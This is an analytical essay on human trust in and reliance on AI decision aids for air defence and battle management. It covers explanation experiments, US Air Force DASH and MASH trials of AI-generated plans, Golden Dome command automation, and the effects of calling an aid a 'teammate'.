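The rise in trust without a rise in accuracy is consistent with a broader claim by Myke Cohen, who studies human–AI systems. He writes in *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that substantial evidence shows transparent design can increase trust without improving decisions. He cites the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as examples of overtrust, but no explanation from a computer misled either crew. The experimental evidence is more relevant, and it is mixed.

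The largest recent experiment supports the complaint, although it measured reliance rather than trust. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people online to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation written by the model.

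No kind of explanation changed accuracy much. But people followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, whether the prediction was right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared. GPT-4o, which wrote the explanations, is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and do not expect very different results, but they have not tested the newer ones on people.

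An explanation that makes people rely more on an aid can raise accuracy in a laboratory and still make an air-defence crew more dangerous. Suppose it makes people accept 10 percentage points more of the aid's recommendations, right and wrong alike. If the aid is right 80% of the time, then in every 100 cases people accept eight more good recommendations and two more bad ones, a net gain of six correct decisions. But if accepting a bad recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a good one, because it means firing on a friendly aircraft, the two extra mistakes outweigh the eight extra successes.

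One experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this pattern. In it, 73 students made a similar choice between vehicles, with a recommendation that was correct 80% of the time. Adding levels 2 and 3 to the display raised the share of correct recommendations that students accepted from 88% to 92%, but did not help them reject wrong ones. Students became more willing to agree with the recommendations, but their ability to tell correct ones from wrong ones did not change.

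Yet when the same researchers pooled their work with this task, they found that greater transparency did help people use the advice more accurately. It also shortened decisions, reduced perceived workload and raised trust. The researchers suggest that the single experiment may have come out differently because students had previewed each mission before the advice appeared, and because the two displays alternated unpredictably, which may have kept them from learning to use the fuller one. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), an earlier review by the originators of the three-level model, also reports that performance improved consistently as machines became more transparent. They were summarising their own studies, so the Australian results are the more independent support.

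Explanations may also help people who trust an aid too little. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When given a text or bar-chart explanation, those with no experience of AI switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one about three-quarters of the time, more often than with no explanation. Participants with AI experience did so only about half the time with either type of explanation. A display that corrects undertrust in operators new to AI might therefore do little for those who have used it before.

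In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, although they knew it had been right about 76% of the time. They would have done much better by deferring to it. When they were then shown explanations, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not improve.

Explanations improved decisions in some of these experiments but not in others, probably partly because some explanations were easier to check. In the Australian task, if the computer had overlooked a condition such as traffic, its symbol was missing from the chart, and a student could notice the omission by looking at the map. GPT-4o's explanations were arguments for a conclusion, and an argument for a wrong prediction can read as well as one for a right prediction. For an air-defence aid, this favours "no IFF reply, height falling", which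 the operator can compare with the track, over a fluent paragraph on why the contact is probably hostile.

People do not always look for an aid's errors, even when the display can reveal them. Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose the fuller display for each mission, which took no extra time and added no clutter. Across two experiments, the students chose it in only 41% of missions, more often when the mission seemed hard, and their decisions were no better than with a fixed display. In the first experiment, telling them that a mistake would have worse consequences did not make them choose it more often. A crew under attack seems even less likely to ask for an aid's reasons. A single figure for the aid's confidence is quicker to read, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, another experiment with the vehicle task, found that confidence information did not improve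 accuracy, while showing the reasoning did.

An explanation can also take attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a test with hospital shift plans, which, like courses of action, assign people to tasks over time. Several participants said that explanations made them more willing to act on the AI's advice. But explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted, their confidence or their scores on a trust questionnaire. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan, which suggests that they read the explanation instead of checking the plan. An air-defence operator who did the same could read that an aircraft was descending and miss a height trace that showed it climbing.

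## US Air Force trials of AI-generated courses of action

Most participants in those experiments were students or online volunteers. In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI planning tools with trained air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from consoles in the air or on the ground. It held three two-week trials in Las Vegas under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each trial, software developers worked beside the battle managers to build tools for one kind of decision.

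Battle management is broader than air defence. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* lists problems from the third trial, including planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship adrift at sea. But battle managers, like air-defence crews, have to match weapons to targets before time runs out. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the second trial's scenario was mainly about attacking but included the Army's THAAD batteries and the Navy's destroyers, which both defend against missiles.

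### From one decision to a whole plan

In the first trial, in April 2025, US and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions towards an object, from attacking it to resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that they first played a combat scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with software that five teams had just written. With the software, they decided seven times as fast on average. The tools produced three times as many valid solutions as the crews did alone, with about the same error rate. Because the crews worked without the software first, some of the speed gain may have come from practice.

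The second trial, in July, involved choosing weapons for a target already identified. An option could combine a bomb on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, a reconnaissance aircraft and a data link between them. Seven teams built software to rank the options. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, and two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people. One vendor's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

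Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the trials, was more reserved. He told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people had taken 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports an example from Claude in which a plan used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, an error that anyone who had not checked the forecast would miss. Claude blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in checks.

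The size of the speed advantage depends on how it is measured. Comparing eight seconds with 16 minutes gives a factor of 120. Breaking Defense compared the time per plan and got a factor of 400. Both figures leave out the time a person needs to read ten plans and choose one. Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, gave DefenseScoop a factor of only 16.

British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians for the third trial, in September. The task was to produce whole courses of action, including the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance that an attack needs. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. 97% of the best AI tool's plans met that standard, and the tools could produce plans in under a minute. Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations, or outputs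 made up by the software.

### What the 97% measures

Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons to treat the comparison with caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved other kinds of warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also kept everyone under stress and gave them unclassified approximations of the classified networks and weapons data they normally use.

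People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how likely each weapon was to succeed. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it. The company with the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet in advance and translated the written guidance for its software. In a war, somebody would have to redo that work whenever the orders or the data changed. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's scheme, generating a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

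The comparison is also between the best tool and the human plans as a whole. The published results do not include scores for the other tools or the best human team. They also do not include a score for people and software working together, which is how the Air Force intends to use the tools.

The infrared mistake from July would have been hard to repeat in September, because the simulation could not fully represent weather and staff introduced it by hand as events such as airfield closures and delays. The 97% result is therefore not evidence that developers had fixed the earlier fault. Nor is the absence of hallucinations, since the July plan had omitted an important factor but contained nothing invented.

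The July trial did not test identification, which is an even larger gap for air defence. It began with a target that had already been identified, whereas the crews in the earlier shootdowns had working weapons but the wrong identity for the aircraft. A tool that scored 97% on such a test could still have produced a plan to shoot down the Tornado, with no errors that the test would detect.

### Three hundred answers to each problem

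Six thousand solutions to 20 problems in an hour is 300 solutions per problem, with a new problem every three minutes on average. A battle manager who needed ten seconds to judge each solution could check only 18 of the 300 before the next problem arrived, and would need almost 17 hours to check all 6,000. Somebody therefore has to decide which few options the operator sees, and that decision is part of the interface. The July tools ranked their options by how well they suited the commander's intent and the changing situation. Rovira and colleagues showed in their artillery experiment that mistakes in a ranked list can mislead people much as a single bad recommendation does.

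A choice of ten plans gives less protection when errors share a cause, as many did in July. If one change to the algorithm would have raised validity from 70% to more than 90%, about two-thirds or more of that vendor's invalid recommendations had the same cause. If the errors had been independent and 30% of plans were invalid, the chance that all ten were bad would have been about 1 in 170,000.

Suppose 90 of the 300 options use an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, and the software rates that weapon highly because it is cheap and close to the target. All of the top ten options could then be useless, even though 210 options lower down the list would work and the tool's overall validity would be 70%. An operator who sees only ten options needs to know how often those ten include a good one.

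Designers could choose the options in other ways, each with its own cost.

| Options on the screen | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| The ten with the highest scores | Quick to read if the scores are sound | All ten may contain the same mistake |
| The best option for each type of weapon | A mistake about one type leaves the others usable | Some options may be much worse than those left out |
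| All options that pass conditions the operator sets, such as "works in cloud" | The operator can apply knowledge that the software lacks | Setting conditions takes time, and the operator may forget one |

The second approach seems the safest default when a crew has a minute or two, because it protects against faults that nobody has noticed. With ten seconds left, even three options may be too many. A list of weapons also doesn't include the option to hold fire, so in air defence the designer would have to add it.

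The most useful options may be the hardest to check. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in July, told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft for a job that a satellite might do without endangering a crew. He saw the value of software that suggested such alternatives, but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Someone who does not know a system well is unlikely to notice a subtle mistake in a plan that uses it.

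Major General Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued in 2025 for keeping AI to narrow uses at first, so that operators would have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and could check them (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). This would make mistakes easier to catch but give up some of the unfamiliar options that Mucheberger valued. A Patriot officer, for instance, can judge a plan to fire a Patriot much better than a plan to leave the target to a destroyer.

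### What the Air Force reported about trust

The published accounts of the three trials include no measure of trust or reliance. According to the U.S. Department of War, the 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected data on performance, workload and "teaming dynamics". The results the Air Force released concern speed, quantity and accuracy.

The Air Force's published evidence on trust consists of remarks by participants. After the first trial, it reported "anecdotal evidence" that the tools had made battle managers more confident in their decisions. After the third, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said she had begun as a sceptic but her trust had grown. She described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not perfect. That sounds like a sensible degree of trust, but the remark comes from an article by the Air Force's own public affairs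 staff, and nobody has reported how often she or anyone else accepted a bad plan.

In July, the software often displayed the reasons for its ranking, and DefenseScoop reports that this gave battle managers more confidence. But the experiments on transparency showed that displaying reasons can raise confidence without improving decisions.

The trials may also have produced more trust than the finished tools would. Participants sat next to the developers, told them what was wrong and watched them fix it. In Lee and See's terms, they learned about the tool's process and purpose as well as its performance. A crew that receives the software later will learn about it only from training and the display.

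The July trial offered a good opportunity to measure reliance because about 30% of one tool's recommendations were invalid, so researchers did not need to plant errors. They could have compared how often battle managers chose its valid and invalid recommendations. If the managers had chosen both equally often, their review would not have reduced the share of invalid choices.

Claude said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. That check becomes harder to sustain as the software improves. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the bad plans and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones. Out of 100 plans from a tool that is right 70% of the time, the reviewer rejects 15 bad plans and 7 good ones. With a tool that is right 97% of the time, the reviewer rejects one or two bad plans and about ten good ones. A reviewer who later learns that most of those rejections were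 mistakes may reasonably conclude that checking does more harm than good. Rejecting a good plan does little harm when nine others are available, but a missile crew may have time for only one.

People can also trust AI too little. The War Zone describes tests in which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, put AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

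### Longer chains in 2026

In a May 2026 trial called MASH, the Air Force combined the three decisions from 2025 into one process. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons, and a third added the supporting forces. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that different companies built the three tools in each simulation. Space Force members worked alongside the Air Force's battle managers for the first time.

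Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the software it could complete five or six in that time. Each task therefore took about ten minutes, although the 2025 tools had produced their plans within a minute. People presumably spent much of the remaining time reading, checking and adjusting the plans. Ten minutes is a great improvement for planning a strike, but it is longer than the 9.7 minutes that the ballistic missile in the simulation by Jones and colleagues would have taken to arrive.

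Errors can also accumulate across a chain of tools. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and no later tool can correct an earlier mistake, the final plan is sound only about 73% of the time. If the first tool misjudges what to do about the target, an operator who sees only the final plan may find nothing wrong with the choice of weapon.

In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley describes a single user interface that looked the same whichever company's software was running behind it. Operators had only one display to learn, and the Air Force could replace a tool without retraining them. But if the Air Force replaced a tool that was right 97% of the time with one that was right 70% of the time, the screen could look the same, and crews might trust the new tool as much as the old one. Showing which tool had produced a plan, and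 how well that tool had done on similar problems, would reduce this risk.

In July 2026, a member of the Space Force led the crew in another DASH trial. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the scenario's rules of engagement changed while the crew was working, and that software showed operators and vendors measurements of the process during the trial. A photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows researchers analysing the operators' workload. The Air Force published no figures for trust, reliance or the viability of the plans from either 2026 trial, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the May data were still being analysed.

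Ohlund wants future trials to present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be more like the decision faced on Vincennes or Gettysburg. A score such as "97% viable" would also be harder to define, so researchers would have more reason to study how people weigh the advice.

### Doctrine, training and permissions

Air Force leaders now want AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Better software alone would not make officers less reluctant to break doctrine, and an agent that needs approval for each step saves little time.

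Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall thinks simulations and exercises will be key to building operators' trust in the drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). A RAND report, described in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026), recommends short certificates that build up AI skills over time. Both proposals could help, but practice does not calibrate trust unless the software sometimes fails during it. Patriot crews also practised before 2003, and they learned to trust the system.

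Some in industry want permissions to expand until people leave the loop. Michael Hiatt is chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes microwave weapons against drones. According to Barrett (2026) in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, he told an Air Force conference that people should be in the loop at first, but should eventually start it and then stay outside. He was describing trust in the weapon, rather than in the identification of the target, when he said that an operator with seconds to act will press the button if they know the weapon will work and will save scarce interceptors.

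*Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that the danger comes from weaker human engagement, such as passive oversight and unclear responsibility, rather than from autonomy itself. If that is right, a person who starts the process and then only watches would be in one of the worst positions to catch a mistake.

### AI in the command of Golden Dome

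In air and missile defence, these questions apply most directly to Golden Dome. In 2025 the Army described how it might automate the work of air-defence consoles that could support Golden Dome. It would list what operators do at each console, define the data behind each decision, and then write AI algorithms to process those data (Defense News, *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025). This approach would probably capture routine work well, but it could also reproduce operators' bad habits, such as treating a missing IFF reply as evidence without checking whether IFF is working.

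Officials and experts have disagreed about how much people would still do. Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reports that Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, believes mass attacks leave too little time for human input. In February 2026, a Pentagon official described a more modest role for AI to Breaking Defense, saying it would sort large amounts of data and quickly present options to decision-makers (*To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform*, 2026).

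General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but compare this plan to a slider without a rule for who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, what the system does with a track that could be a missile launch or debris, and what happens if an enemy learns what triggers more automation. An enemy that knew this might fake a large attack to push the defence into automatic mode, or keep an attack small enough to leave slow human approval in place.

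Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to write the rules in advance and rehearse them. They point to Israel, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human involvement. The comparison supports rehearsal more than automatic firing, because a mistaken interception cannot be undone, whereas a false warning sends people to shelters unnecessarily.

They also complain that the contracts so far have bought interceptors and launches, but not the rules that connect a sensor to a weapon. The programme has been working on command software, though. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* reports that Guetlein made it his top priority for 2026 and described it as a "glue layer" on top of existing command systems. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests, one of them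 in June, checked this software and new links between sensors and weapons. Officials have not said whether the tests examined how operators used the software's advice. In August, further tests depended on money that Congress had not yet approved.

A layer on top of other systems would also receive their mistakes. If a battery's computer labelled a jet as a missile, the commander might see only one more missile in the count, and not the missing IFF reply or doubtful flight path that led to the label. A writer in The Space Review argues that the Pentagon should now specify how much of its reasoning a military AI system must display. For Golden Dome, that requirement would have to cover the evidence behind labels it received from other systems.

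Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the command system could spread to American forces overseas. Engineers made a similar move when they adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, the defence against nuclear missiles. Software that treats almost every fast object as an enemy missile may work well during a mass attack on the United States, but a crew in Kuwait would need to know that it does this.

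## Treating the aid as a teammate

The US Air Force described its DASH trials as human–machine teaming, although the battle managers mostly chose among plans that software had produced, as they might with any planning tool. The phrase can mean a division of work, in which software does some tasks and people do others. It can also mean two-way coordination, in which the person and the software share goals, exchange information and adjust to each other. Or it can be just a label that presents the software to operators as a partner. A designer can provide any of these without the others, and they affect trust differently.

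In *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023) use "teamness" for the extent to which a result comes from the interaction itself and cannot be divided into a human part and a machine part. They distinguish this from whether the person sees the machine as a teammate or as human-like. People may say "please" to a computer, or call it "she", and still describe it afterwards as an object.

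### One contact, four arrangements

Suppose an unidentified aircraft is 45 kilometres from a warship and closing at 250 metres a second, so the crew has three minutes before it arrives. It is descending and has not answered IFF. The air-defence officer knows that two friendly jets are late returning to the carrier, but the aid does not have this information.

If the aid is an ordinary tool, the officer selects the track and reads "unknown, descending, no IFF reply, threat high". He remembers the jets, so he radios the carrier. He has to watch forty other tracks while he waits for an answer.

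Under a division of work, the aid monitors those forty tracks and calculates the last moment at which an interceptor could still launch. The officer relies on the aid more, whatever he thinks of it, because the plan assigns it the monitoring. His trust should depend on how well it does that job. The main danger is a gap between his job and the aid's. If he assumes the aid is checking for returning jets when it checks only for missiles, nobody is looking for the jets.

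With two-way coordination, the officer enters "two friendly jets overdue", and the aid checks the track against the jets' planned route and shows that they match. It also delays its prompt to fire while he is talking to the carrier, unless the launch deadline is close. He may come to trust the aid more because it responds to what he tells it. Some of that extra trust would be deserved, since an aid that uses his knowledge should be right more often.

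But coordination can also lead an officer to count his own opinion twice. Suppose the sensor data give even odds that an aircraft is hostile, and the officer has a hunch that favours hostile by 4 to 1. If he enters the hunch, the aid will show an 80% chance that the aircraft is hostile. If he treats that figure as independent of his hunch and adds the hunch again, he will reach 94%, although the evidence supports only 80%. To prevent this, the display would have to show how much of the figure came from him.

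Instructors can introduce a decision aid as a member of the crew, and word its message as "I recommend that we engage", without changing its software or data. The aid is then right exactly as often as before, so any change in the officer's trust has nothing to do with the aid's trustworthiness. The teammate label might improve calibration in a crew that trusted the aid too little, but only by luck, because it would raise trust just as much when identification friend or foe (IFF) had failed.

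### What the word "teammate" does

Several recent experiments have varied the label while keeping the AI the same. None of them involved air-defence crews, and their results conflict.

In one experiment in *What's in a Name?* (2026), 505 American students read about an AI that joined a team at work, described to half of them as a "tool" and to the other half as a "teammate". Those who read "teammate" thought the AI had more agency, meaning the ability to plan and pursue goals, and more capacity for feelings. Students who saw more agency in the AI had more cognitive trust in it, which is the belief that it is competent and dependable. Those who thought it more capable of feeling had more affective trust, the sense that it cares about them. Through these perceptions, the "teammate" label raised cognitive trust by about 0.15 points and affective trust by about 0.13 on seven-point scales.

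The label also had a negative effect. Once the researchers had controlled for the students' beliefs about the AI's mind, those who read "teammate" found the AI less useful and harder to deal with, and were less keen to use it. The two effects partly cancelled each other out, so researchers who measured only the overall effect could easily have concluded that the label did nothing.

The belief that the aid has agency is the more worrying result for air defence. A human colleague who wants to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft will look out for them without being asked. A crew that thinks its aid has goals may expect it to do the same, even if nobody has programmed it to check the flight schedule.

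People may react more strongly when they actually work with the AI. In *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate*, Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025) had 778 people work online with a commercial language model on a shared task. Participants trusted the model significantly more when the researchers presented it as a teammate, and they wrote to it in a more positive tone. Their earlier experience with AI also predicted how they saw the model. Flathmann and colleagues regard the higher trust as a benefit, but in a weapons system that would be true only if trust had been too low. Trust ratings and tone also don't measure whether people caught the model's mistakes.

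*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) came closer to measuring that. Participants watched videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then answered factual questions with help from Theta, a fictitious model that the researchers had set up to give some wrong answers. The videos changed what people believed about the models' minds, but the researchers found no effect on how much people relied on Theta's answers overall.

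Operators may also ignore the label. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, in *Working With AI*, asked 217 people to imagine a job with an AI that was either a tool or a teammate. According to a summary in *Emerging Scholars' Showcase*, people did not necessarily see the AI in the role the researchers had given it. Those who saw it as a teammate reported a more cohesive team. But people who already like an AI may be more willing to think of it as a teammate, so this finding does not show that a commander can create cohesion by calling the aid one.

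Calling the aid a teammate could do most harm by making operators check its advice less. Nosratabadi (2026), in *Data for "The Teammate Trap"*, describes an experiment in which 400 people screened venture-capital investments with an AI framed as either an analytical tool or a collaborative teammate. According to the accompanying paper's title, the teammate framing "induces social loafing", which means making less effort when others share the work. An air-defence operator who checked less would still press the approval button, so the records would show that a human had approved every shot.

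*AI Framing and Review Behavior*, a trial registered for January 2026, has a design that air-defence researchers could copy. The researchers introduce an assistant to human-resources and finance professionals as an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. The professionals then review documents that contain planted errors, and the main measure is how many they find. An air-defence version could mislabel a few friendly jets as missiles and vary only what the instructors call the aid.

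### Voice, form and manner

Designers can present an aid as a teammate without using the word, for example by giving it a name, a face or a voice. Glikson and Woolley's *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review of about twenty years of experiments, found that trust depends on an AI's capabilities and on the form it takes. Reliability, transparency and a responsive manner mattered for cognitive trust, while human-like traits mattered mainly for emotional trust. Glikson and Woolley cautioned that most of the evidence came from short, small experiments, and that trust may develop differently over years of high-stakes work.

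An air-defence aid is usually embedded software, and an operator may not think of it as something to trust or distrust. The crew that fired on the Tornado saw a missile symbol, which looked like a fact. If a voice had said "I classify this as a missile", the crew might have recognised more easily that this was a judgement and could be wrong. This is a reasonable argument for making the aid's presentation a little human-like. But people also judge confidence from tone, so a synthetic voice that sounds equally calm at 55% and 99% confidence would mislead them.

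*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that a human-like design made people in several countries see an AI as more human, but that the effects on trust varied around the world. In a coalition that shares one system, the same voice may therefore affect some crews' trust differently from others'.

The researchers measured trust partly with a game. Each participant had 100 points and could send some to the AI, which received triple that amount and decided how much to return. Participants knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so the amount they sent depended largely on what they expected from its motives. An officer deciding whether to believe an identification doesn't have to judge the aid's motives in this way, because an air-defence aid gains nothing by misleading him. The game is therefore better evidence about how people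 approach an AI socially than about whether they would follow its advice on a track.

### Agreeing, acknowledging and delegating

The wording of a single prompt can also affect trust. Dubois and Raymond (2024) studied this in their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Impact of Language Manipulation on Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*. They built on an earlier experiment, apparently the one in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

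In the earlier experiment, 192 online workers and graduate students played image analysts. Each saw 21 pictures in which a simulated AI had marked and counted objects. One group had to agree or disagree with the AI's advice, while the other only had to acknowledge it. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate that decision to AI in future. They had between 5 and 35 seconds for the rating and could not move on sooner.

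The AI was right only 48% of the time, which the participants did not know. The researchers told them that the advice came from several systems, so that they would not try to learn how reliable any one system was. Participants who had to agree or disagree with the advice were consistently more willing to delegate than those who only acknowledged it.

If the question had only recorded opinions that people already held, asking it should not have changed how often they delegated. Suppose 60% of people agree with the advice, and 80% of those who agree and 20% of those who disagree would delegate. Overall, 56% would delegate (60% × 80% + 40% × 20%), and the rate should be the same for people who form the same opinions without being asked. The researchers counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate, and found that the two groups' rates differed at most of the time limits.

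They explain the mismatch with quantum probability, a kind of mathematics in which measuring something can change it. The mathematics can be useful even if nothing quantum happens in the brain. Asking people for an opinion seems to have changed it. It is less clear why the change favoured the AI. Closer attention to advice that was wrong more than half the time should have made people less willing to delegate, unless the pictures were too ambiguous for them to spot the errors. Giving a verdict may have made people feel more in control, and so more comfortable delegating the next one.

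Dubois and Raymond added explicit trust language to this middle step, the decision about the AI's advice, to see how the wording influenced trust. They do not give the result in their abstract. If a prompt such as "Do you trust this advice?" made people more willing to delegate than "Do you agree?", a question meant to measure trust would also raise it, and researchers who interrupt a crew with trust questionnaires would have to allow for that effect. If it made people less willing, the same prompt might be an easy way to encourage caution.

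The finding about agreeing matters for air defence because designers often add a confirmation step to make operators stop and think. In this experiment, such a step made people say they were readier to hand over the next decision. However, their ratings were about cataloguing pictures, and no lives were at stake. An officer who has just agreed that a track is hostile might be readier to let the aid classify the next one, but that would need testing with officers and tracks.

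An aid's wording might change how much people rely on it without changing how much they trust it. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which assertive wording increased reliance on an AI but not trust in it. It also cites a study by Katelyn Morrison and colleagues that found no direct effect of assertiveness on reliance. If Zhang's result holds under time pressure, operators could approve more shots in response to "Engage now" than to "Engagement recommended", and a trust questionnaire would not reveal the difference.

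### The case for a partner

Under supervisory control, the human's job is to check the machine, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that people are suited to it. They give the example of airport security, where software compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph and an officer approves or rejects the result. The software can already match faces more accurately than people do, so the officer may introduce more errors than he removes by overruling it, but he adds nothing if he never does.

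Cohen and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a person in charge. Law and ethics often require it, and some emergencies need a solution that nobody has programmed. When geese disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York in 2009, its pilots landed it on the Hudson River and everyone aboard survived. Cohen and colleagues also point to a 2005 chess tournament in which amateurs working with computers beat both grandmasters and computers playing alone. The chess example is weaker now, because programs have become so strong that a human partner probably adds little. Chess also has fixed rules and complete information, which air-defence crews never have.

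Chiou and Lee take the argument further in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. (This is Jessica Lee, not the Lee of Lee and See.) They say that research on supervisory control has treated the operator as an information processor and tried to correct trust by showing the right information at the right time. But in complex work, the person and the machine will always know different things, and some decisions remain hard whatever the screen shows. More information can tire people until they hand over both the work and their sense of responsibility for it. Chiou and Lee therefore want designers to consider how a machine responds to the person as well as what it displays.

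They call this quality responsivity, the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully as the situation changes. They propose five criteria for it. The air-defence examples in the table are illustrations.

| Criterion | What the machine should do | Air-defence example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Have what it needs for the task, and report in time when it does not | Report that it is receiving no IFF data |
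| Human-centred | Anticipate the person's needs and detect missed signals | Repeat an alert that the officer has not opened |
| Collaboration | Make clear who is doing what, and take suitable initiative | Show that it is watching the other tracks while the officer calls the carrier |
| Contextualisation | Follow changes in the surroundings and in itself | Allow for radar coverage that has only just returned |
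| Prioritisation | Put shared goals above the individual operator's | Advise a battery to save an interceptor that the battalion will need |

Some of this restates the older approach, because a report that IFF is down is just information. The criteria add more when they concern timing and initiative. Chiou and Lee point out that a very fast answer can be a harmful interruption. A recommendation that appears after one second, while the officer is listening to the carrier's reply, may be worse than the same one five seconds later.

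The last criterion could also justifiably reduce trust. A battery crew under attack might learn that its aid had advised holding fire partly to save missiles for somebody else. Human commanders give such orders too, but the crew knows where those orders come from. If an aid is designed to serve the battalion's goals, the battery's screen would have to show that.

The evidence for the criteria is still thin. The project's own experts listed 15 known problems between people and machines and sorted them into the five groups. They searched for published studies and found 2,981 titles, 315 of which they ranked as highly relevant. They report substantial support for the criteria and no gaps. But their search terms included words that reflect the criteria, such as "adaptability", so the search was more likely to find support than to reveal omissions. They planned to turn the criteria into a scoring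 guide and test it with human participants.

*Exploring the Potential of a Machine Teammate* (Barton and Chuprevich, 2022) applies the idea of teaming to the Vincennes shootdown. It uses cause-and-effect diagrams to show where an AI might have taken over tasks from the overloaded crew and regulated their communications. The paper is a thought exercise, but it suggests a kind of help that a better display could not give, because the senior air-defence officer on Vincennes relied on spoken reports instead of his console. Software that compared them with the recorded track could have announced "Climbing, 11,000 feet" on the voice circuit he was listening to.

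Such an announcement would have had to compete with a petty officer calling out a descent in every pause. The crew might also have dismissed it as a malfunction. Speech software could also have mistaken "eleven miles" for "eleven thousand feet", the same error the investigators suspected the crew had made.

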